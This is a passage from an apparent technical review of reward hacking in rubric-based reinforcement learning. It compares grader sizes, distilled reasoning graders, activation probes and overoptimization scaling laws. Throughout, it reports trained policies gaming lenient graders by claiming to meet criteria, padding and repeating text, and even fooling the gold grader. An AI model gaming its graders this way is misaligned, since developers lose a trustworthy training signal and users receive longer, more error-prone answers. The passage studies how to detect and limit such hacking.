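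*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit of the same leniency. As training went on, a policy's answers increasingly included statements that they met the requirements, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for, and the grader could still give them high scores. By step 600, all eight answers in a group received full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score provided no training signal on those prompts. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded the answers with a prompt that tells the grader to give no credit for such statements and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepts.

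### How far to trust the panel

All the exploitation rates depend on the panel being right when it rejects a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against expert verdicts on answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using about 3,200 verdicts in medicine and about 3,200 in science. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
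| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The two training graders differ by only four to six points here, but by the end of medical training the exploitation rate was about three times as high with the weaker grader.

In the table, GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts as well as the panel does, so we can't assume from these scores that the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as a conservative lower bound on the hacking that people would find, because they count a credit as wrong only if all three models reject it. But the panel's macro-F1 of about 80 is too low to guarantee that the rates are a lower bound. The comparison between the two training graders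 is safer, since the same panel judged both.

Another risk is that a policy learns to fool the panel as well as the training grader. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies exploited graders of every size tested when the graders did not write out their reasoning. When the training grader did write out its reasoning, the policies learned to write answers that also fooled the reference grader, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

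Some researchers avoid the problem by using tasks where they know the right reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares several imperfect rewards for written explanations with an exact measure of their quality. One reward could not detect padding, and its scores were near perfect while the true quality fell further and further behind. A language-model grader did much better, and the policy trained with it kept pace with one trained on the exact measure. Using a model as grader therefore does not always lead to hacking, though a task with an exact measure of quality may be easier to grade than medical advice.

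In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in the grader to see when the policy begins to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments with eight planted biases, in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. The longest medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted 475 steps, so a longer run might still uncover a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, even though its exploitation rate was steady.

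### A stopping signal without a grader

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and let it write an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. They then compare how probable that answer is under the same policy without and with the rubric:

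$$\Delta_t = \ell_t(y \mid x) - \ell_t(y \mid x, \text{rubric})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token at checkpoint $t$. The gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write such an answer when it cannot see the rubric. As the policy learns to write that way without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops closing or begins to widen, the developer should stop training.

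Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, selecting a checkpoint by the gap gave the panel's best checkpoint for the policies with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and one 75 steps too early for the policy with 32 billion. The selected checkpoints were at most 0.13 points below the best panel reward, while the checkpoints with the highest training reward were 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

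Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the gap closed because answers written with the rubric in view got worse until they resembled the ordinary ones. The panel graded those answers too, and in medicine they earned between 75% and 83% throughout training. Longer answers do not explain the result either. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one, yet the weak runs were the ones where the gap stopped closing.

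This check also shows how little the policy learned. Before training, the policy scored 75% with the panel when it could read the rubric and 25% when it could not. Training with the weak grader closed only about a quarter of that gap. The signal helps a developer keep the best checkpoint of a run, but it cannot make up for the learning lost by training with a weak grader.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

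Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same models judged both times, a more capable grader would probably not have removed the conflict.

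In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

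Overall quality fell less with the strong grader. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest to parity in rubric-free comparisons, but it won only 37.6% of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the content of the rubrics. They classified the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% is for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but cannot foresee every way an answer might be wrong, too long or irrelevant.

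The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. The share of "include" criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' safety rating dropped slightly. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The longer answers contained more incorrect claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the question, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change. These correlations do not prove that the rubrics caused the extra length or errors.

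The strength of the judges' preference for the untrained model depends partly on their instructions. Under the rubric-free prompt, they must count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues tested this prompt and a different one on a policy whose answers were almost three times as long as the untrained model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. They did not retest the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, and nobody has published human preferences between these answers. The 78.4% is therefore weaker evidence than the growth in false claims.

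On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight depends on avoiding something. That cannot explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub in both cases and the judges saw no rubric. The difference must come from the prompts themselves. Answers to them grew to only 1.7 times their original length. The judges rated the answers to these prompts slightly lower after training, even though the same kind of training raised HealthBench scores by ten points.

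Ryu and colleagues repeated the experiment independently, with the same dataset and starting model. Their training grader was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had matched frontier models' verdicts better than GPT-OSS-120B did in their own test. With the usual rubric reward, the trained policy won 38.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model in science, almost the same as in the earlier study. In medicine it won only 3.1%, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters. When asked whether allergies can cause coughing, it wrote a complete answer, signed off, and then repeated much of the same advice under new headings until the text ended in mid-sentence. Each repetition gives the grader another chance to find something that meets a criterion, and the policy loses no reward for repeating itself.

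They also tested two obvious repairs to the rubrics. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, raised the medical win rate only to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing "avoid" criteria raised it to 8.5%. The first result is unsurprising, since two extra criteria carry little weight in a list of about 26. The second is harder to explain if the balance of weights is the main problem. A single verdict on whether a long answer contains any false or unnecessary statement may be too coarse to guide the policy, because an answer that removes nine errors out of ten still fails. Ryu and colleagues had far more success with a reward that checks the answer sentence by sentence. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to find and repair defects in the rubric before training.

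## Small judges trained to imitate a larger one

Researchers take graders of several sizes from one model family and train them all to imitate the same larger model, called the gold model. They then use the gold model to score the policies trained against each grader. The aim is to isolate the effect of grader size better than Mahmoud and colleagues could with their two graders. Researchers can also choose whether the graders reason before scoring. The drawback is that the gold model's scores become the definition of quality.

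### The origin of the design

The design comes from work on learned reward models that predates the use of rubrics as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimize a policy against an imperfect reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimized a policy against each small model while tracking the gold model's score.

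The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the original one, which measures how far training has moved the policy. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gains, and $\beta$ governs how quickly further optimization reduces them. A similar formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, fitted best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

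In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero shows what this does to the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the gold score peaks at 1.4, at a distance of 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.8 and moves it out to a distance of 4.5. In both cases the score returns to its starting level at $e$ times the peak distance and keeps falling after that. A larger reward model therefore delays the decline and lets the policy reach a higher gold score first, but the score still eventually declines for any $\beta$ above zero.

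The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalizing the policy for moving away from that point helped no more than stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

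Later studies have found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. At every size, the best attainable gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the small models learned from. That quantity increases by only 40% over the range tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000. However, this study selected among answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

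### Imitating GPT-OSS-120B

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to language-model graders in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their strong training grader. It read a prompt and an answer and gave the answer an integer score from 0 to 9. Because it scored each answer as a whole rather than against separate criteria, and most of the experiment used no rubrics, the study is relevant to rubric-based training mainly by analogy.

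The gold grader's scores gave Liu and colleagues about 164,000 training examples, which they used to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning graders learned to output the score straight away. The reasoning graders first learned to reproduce the gold grader's written reasoning along with its score, which is a form of distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning of their own, with a reward that depends on the gap between the grader's score $\hat{s}$ and the gold score $s$:

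$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

An output without a valid score earned a reward of −1. Missing by one point lowered the reward by about 0.01 and missing by three lowered it by 0.11, so small errors hardly mattered. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed grader outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%. Reasoning graders cost more to train and run, so Liu and colleagues trained none larger than 8 billion parameters.

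They measured agreement with the gold grader on 738 fixed answers, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning grader rose from 41.73 before fine-tuning to 87.82 after it. The reasoning graders reached 85.94 with 4 billion parameters and 89.34 with 8 billion. A developer going by these figures would have picked the 14B non-reasoning grader over the 4B reasoning one.

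Liu and colleagues then used the graders to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. To get a finer reward than a whole number, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the grader gave it. This makes ties within a group of answers less likely. During training, both the training grader and the gold grader scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

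### Larger graders only delay the decline

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning graders ended up with the highest possible score, 9, from their training grader. The gold grader's scores rose and then fell for every policy and grader size. Larger graders generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as the 2022 formula would suggest, but even the 14-billion-parameter grader did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy using the 14B grader and a penalty for moving away from the original model. They tried four penalty strengths, and the gold score still fell each time.

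Delaying the decline in gold score can justify the expense of a larger grader, because the training budget may run out before the decline begins. In a longer run, a larger grader gives the developer more time to stop, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the training reward, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

Size had an even larger effect in an experiment with untrained graders. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a Qwen2.5 policy with half a billion parameters on school maths problems. The grader saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and judged, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was right. The table shows how much the policy learned to fool each of seven graders. In the third column, 0% means the grader accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 100% means it accepts all of them. The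 policy solved 33% of the test problems before training.

| Grader | Steps until half fooled | Fooled, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 192 | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | 83% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19 | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 85% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger grader was harder to fool and did less damage to the policy, but size was a poor predictor across families. OLMo-2-7B was fooled about as much as the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and more than twice as much as the Qwen grader of the same size.

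Wang's runs may have been too short to show whether Qwen2.5-7B is a real exception to the rule that size only delays hacking. It was still rejecting about half of all wrong answers at the end, but the runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, and Liu and colleagues trained for several times as long. The figure of 192 steps is an estimate, because three of the four runs with that grader ended before it accepted half of the wrong answers.

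The table also gives stronger evidence that small graders harm the policy than that large graders help it. Rewarding this policy for correct answers did not measurably improve it either. A policy three times the size improved by about 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but none of the graders tested with it produced a detectable gain.

### A 4-billion-parameter grader that reasons

With the 4B and 8B reasoning graders, by contrast, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader finished with a far higher gold score than the one trained with the 14B non-reasoning grader. Written reasoning seemed to more than make up for the 4B grader's smaller size.

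With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the gold score peaked higher than with the non-reasoning one and then fell less, but it still fell. A small reasoning grader can also use a lot of compute. The 8B version wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning for every answer it scored, while a non-reasoning grader outputs a single digit.

Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. The table lists each grader's agreement with the gold grader on fixed answers, and then the gold score of the policies trained with it.

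| Training grader | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | keeps rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | keeps rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | more severe hacking than medium effort |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | rises, then falls |
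| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.72 | rises, then falls |

Written reasoning alone did not prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tested this by skipping the distillation and training 4B and 8B reasoning graders with only reinforcement learning. These graders reasoned before scoring, but they had seen only the gold grader's scores, not its reasoning. Policies trained against them hacked the reward much as policies trained against the non-reasoning graders had. An untrained Qwen3-4B, which also reasoned before scoring, did little better. It quickly began to give high rewards, but the policy's gold score barely improved.

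Graders trained on longer reasoning also did better. Liu and colleagues distilled an 8B grader from GPT-OSS-120B at each of its low, medium and high reasoning efforts. The graders wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34, respectively. The policies improved in the same order. The low-effort grader may have done worse partly because it had less training data. Liu and colleagues kept only examples on which the gold grader gave the same score as at high effort, which left 125,000 examples for the low setting and about 165,000 for the medium one.

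In the test closest to this report's subject, the 14B non-reasoning grader read a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt before giving its score. Without any fine-tuning, the rubric raised the grader's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, in line with the earlier evidence that rubrics help graders on fixed answers. Fine-tuning helped far more, and after it the rubric added only 1.9 points. Policies trained with the fine-tuned, rubric-guided grader still hacked it. But this grader gave one overall score, as the graders in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment did. Liu and colleagues did not test separate verdicts on each criterion, which might be harder to exploit.

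Agreement on fixed answers barely predicted these outcomes. The grader with the highest agreement in the table was hacked. The 4B grader with distilled reasoning and the 8B grader without it differ in agreement by only 0.05 points, but the gold score rose with one and fell with the other.

Liu and colleagues found the same contrast when an 8B grader compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The reasoning version picked the gold grader's preferred answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning version. Only the policy trained with the reasoning version did well with the gold grader. Comparing every pair in a group made training take about six times as long, so they did not extend this test to more models.

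### When the gold grader is fooled as well

Gupta and Joshi summarize these experiments, in which the policies with the highest gold scores had learned to mislead the gold grader too. The main result therefore shows that training with a small reasoning grader can lead to higher gold scores than training with a larger non-reasoning one, but not that it leads to better answers.

The finding about size still holds because it is based on drops in the gold score. When the training grader's score rises and the gold score drops, the gold grader has evidently detected something that the training grader missed. A rising gold score is ambiguous because it can also come from mistakes the two graders share.

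Liu and colleagues conclude from the controls that a grader needs the gold grader's reasoning to learn from, and that supervising the steps of a judgment may work better than supervising only the result. Another explanation fits the same data. A grader that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B may inherit its weaknesses, so a policy that finds a weakness in the copy has also found one in the original. A grader that learned only from scores would have different weaknesses, and the gold grader would mark down answers that exploited them. On this reading, distillation hid the exploitation from the gold grader without making the small grader any harder to exploit.

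Both explanations could be partly right. The policies may have been genuinely improving in the first several hundred steps, before the gold score rose sharply. Human ratings of answers from those checkpoints would help show whether they were. Another model's ratings would be less convincing, because the finished policies also did well on a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades.

The design adds to the problem because GPT-OSS-120B was used both to train the graders and to evaluate the policies. Mahmoud and colleagues instead evaluated policies with a panel of frontier models that had no part in training either grader, which makes shared blind spots less likely but does not rule them out. Gao and colleagues' warning about policies that manipulate the reward model has turned out to apply to a policy with only 8 billion parameters.

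### A conflicting result on reasoning

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite effect of reasoning in a similar experiment on creative writing. They trained Qwen3 graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used a fixed 32-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. The graders that reasoned before grading were more accurate on fixed answers. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the graders that graded without reasoning produced better policies, judged both by the best checkpoint and by the average of the top five.

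The training methods may account for some of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders with GRPO. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, graders that learned to reason only through GRPO failed as well. Raychev and colleagues also trained their policies differently, using online direct preference optimization, in which the grader picks the better of two new answers and the policy moves towards it. A grader can pick the better answer well even if its scores would be too coarse for GRPO. Their smaller follow-up with a different gold evaluator was inconclusive, so their ranking may depend on which model does the final judging.

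Both experiments found that larger graders helped substantially, even when the grader was already larger than the policy it was training. Raychev and colleagues also found that a reasoning grader could get worse at training policies as its own training continued, even while its accuracy on fixed answers was still improving. The most accurate checkpoint of a grader may therefore not be the best one for training policies.

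### From whole answers to single criteria

*Rubric Dropout* directly tests whether the gold score also rises and falls when the reward comes from rubric verdicts. During training, GPT-4o-mini graded a Qwen3-8B policy's answers against medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold grader on a separate set of HealthBench prompts. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

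Constant leniency or strictness in either grader would not make one score fall while the other rises. GPT-4o-mini was also not trained on Claude's verdicts, so the two graders were less likely to share weaknesses than a distilled grader and its teacher.

The researchers' remedy changes the reward rather than the grader. At each step they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Ignoring half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score reached during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. Like a larger grader, the method reduces the decline but does not prevent it.

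Distillation works for single verdicts as well, at least on fixed answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* trained a small grader on a larger model's judgments, after discarding those that contradicted the known preference between two answers. The small grader's accuracy on 1,500 new pairs rose from 86.3% to 93.2%, which halves the error rate. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains probes to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, a variant that takes less compute.

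In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy figures like these did not predict hacking. The policies in *Think-with-Rubrics* reached their best results after about 90 training steps, too few to show whether a distilled grader stays reliable as training continues. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* was still improving at that point, and its gold score did not begin to fall for another 150 steps.

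## A 1.7-billion-parameter grader read from its internal states

Distillation teaches a small grader to write verdicts like those of a larger one. Another method takes less compute. It leaves the small model unchanged and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues, compares probes with ordinary graders on fixed answers and in training. A policy trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter grader, and the probe also beat probes on larger models. But each policy comes from a single training run, and GPT-4o supplied both the probes' training labels and the final scores.

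### Three ways to read a verdict

Xie and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model reads a question, an answer and one criterion. Usually the model then writes its verdict, here a 1 for met or a 0 for not met, and a program reads it.

Another way is to stop the model just before it answers and look at the probabilities it gives to the words "Yes" and "No". The score for criterion $j$ is the share that goes to "Yes":

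$$p_j = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The score is the probability the model gives "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and the criterion counts as met if the score is above one half. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score is 0.75, even though the model would probably have begun its reply with some other word. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) grades this way with Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, using a single output token per criterion.

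The probe ignores the model's output altogether. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The probe takes the hidden state $h_j$ of the last token in the prompt, from one layer, and turns it into a probability:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot h_j + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $a$ and the constant $b$, so that the probabilities match GPT-4o's verdicts as closely as possible. Xie and colleagues use the weighted average of the probabilities across the rubric as a training reward. This average can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties within a group of answers are less likely than with yes-or-no verdicts.

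The main test on fixed answers used 1,500 questions from Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset, each with two answers: the dataset's reference answer and one written by Qwen3-4B. The probes were trained on 1,000 of the questions and tested on 300. The other 200 were used to choose the layer and the threshold for "met". The table gives macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Model | Generated verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
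|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe on the smallest model scored 0.18 higher than the written verdicts of the largest. Increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the score for written verdicts by 0.20, but the score for probes by only 0.07.

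The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were poor because it credited almost everything. It wrongly credited 33.7% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.2%. The error rates and F1 scores imply that GPT-4o rejected about 38% of the criteria, so the smaller model credited nearly nine in ten of the criteria GPT-4o rejected. Marking every criterion "met" would give a macro-F1 of about 0.38, not far below the model's 0.443. The probe wrongly credited 6.7% of all criteria, or about 18% of those GPT-4o rejected, and wrongly rejected 9.0% of all criteria. Under Gupta and Joshi's rule for random errors, the written verdicts would preserve about 5% of the training signal and the probe's verdicts about 68%.

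One question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars. The answer gives the fusion of hydrogen into helium but doesn't explain that fusion converts mass into energy, which the criterion also requires. In its written verdict, the grader marks the criterion as met because the answer is on the right topic, but the probe classifies the criterion as unmet. The written verdict is an example of the "partial satisfaction" mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found in much larger graders.

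### What the probe detects

Xie and colleagues conclude that small models encode useful information about whether an answer meets a criterion but don't reliably express it in their written verdicts. The table overstates this difference in two ways. The probes learned from thousands of GPT-4o's verdicts, while the model that wrote its own verdicts had no training in grading. The researchers also tuned the probe's threshold on separate questions but fixed the Yes/No threshold at one half. A model that leans towards "Yes" on every criterion would do badly at that threshold, even if it gave higher scores to the criteria that answers met.

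Fine-tuning the models on GPT-4o's verdicts removes the first advantage. It raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe's 0.835. However, the fine-tuning trained the model to list verdicts for a whole rubric, while the test asked for one verdict at a time. In a second dataset, PointRubric, every rubric has two strict criteria and four softer ones. On this dataset, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts reached a weighted accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 87.5% for a probe on the original model. A small model can therefore learn to write good verdicts, at least when all the rubrics follow one format.

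Much of the probe's score may also come from superficial cues. The researchers tried a probe at each of the model's 28 layers. The first layer's probe already had a macro-F1 of 0.738 on the test questions. The best layers reached about 0.84, and only that gain of about 0.1 clearly depends on deeper processing. A single layer can do little to check a physics argument, so the first layer's score probably comes from simpler features, such as the wording of the criterion or the style of the answer. Half the answers were reference answers and the other half came from one model, which makes such features more useful than they would be elsewhere.

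Xie and colleagues also added answers from two unfamiliar models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, to the same test questions. Without retraining, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Half the answers in this larger test were still the familiar ones, so the overall scores understate the drop on the new answers. The probe's raw agreement with GPT-4o fell from 84.3% to 74.6%, which implies only about 65% agreement on the criteria for the new answers. The written verdicts were still much worse overall, with a macro-F1 of 0.394.

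Changing the subject reduced performance less. In a smaller test, a probe trained on science rubrics had a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels. New kinds of answers are a greater concern for reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers move away from those the probe was trained on.

### Training with each grader

Xie and colleagues then used the probes as graders in training. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, writing four answers to each. Only the grader differed between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts. The first column of figures repeats the graders' macro-F1 on fixed answers for comparison. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe used in these runs was a separate one trained on only 500 answers.

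| Training grader | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Grader accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. Of the five policies, the one trained with the most accurate grader was the worst, and the one trained with the least accurate grader was the second best.

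The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and account only for the choice of test prompts. If the scores are treated as independent, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's lead over the 8-billion-parameter generative grader is about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the 8-billion-parameter probe is nearly three standard errors. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs with different random seeds. The safer conclusion is that a grader under 2 billion parameters did roughly as well as a generative grader more than four times its size.

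The final scoring also favours the probes, because they learned to predict GPT-4o's verdicts and GPT-4o then scored the policies. The generative grader had never learned from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gives too much credit for some feature of an answer, the probes probably do too, which raises the final scores of the policies trained with them. Liu and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, with GPT-OSS-120B in both roles.

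In a blind comparison by Xie and colleagues on 100 questions, annotators preferred the answers of the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on 72 questions and those of the untrained model on 6, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. This is good evidence that training improved the answers, although the annotators belonged to the research team. The comparison doesn't show how the graders rank, because the annotators did not compare the trained policies with one another. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Verdicts from GPT-5, used as a second reference grader, matched GPT-4o's fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 0.853.

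The experiment included no policy trained with GPT-4o itself or any other frontier grader, so it can't show how much of a frontier grader's benefit the probe provides. The score of 0.643 might be close to the best this policy could reach, or well below it.

GPT-4o's labels for the 500 answers cost about $2.43, and the frozen probe can grade later runs on similar rubrics without new labels. Over the 800 steps, the probe used 2.33 hours of grading time and the generative grader used 24.98, or 10.7 times as much. The probe shortened the whole run by only about a fifth, because grading calls can run in parallel and the policy still has to write its answers and update its weights.

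### Saturated rewards

To explain why larger probes trained worse policies, Xie and colleagues looked at the rewards at step 800. They suggest that the larger probes gave nearly every answer the maximum reward, which left GRPO with little difference in reward between the answers in a group. The table shows the average reward, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and the number of groups in which all four answers scored above 0.95.

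| Training grader | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Saturated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generated verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

There is theory to support this explanation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still teach slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The speed of ordinary policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart they are. Let $V$ be the average variance of the rewards that the grader gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount then grows at least in proportion to

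$$V^{-1/3}$$

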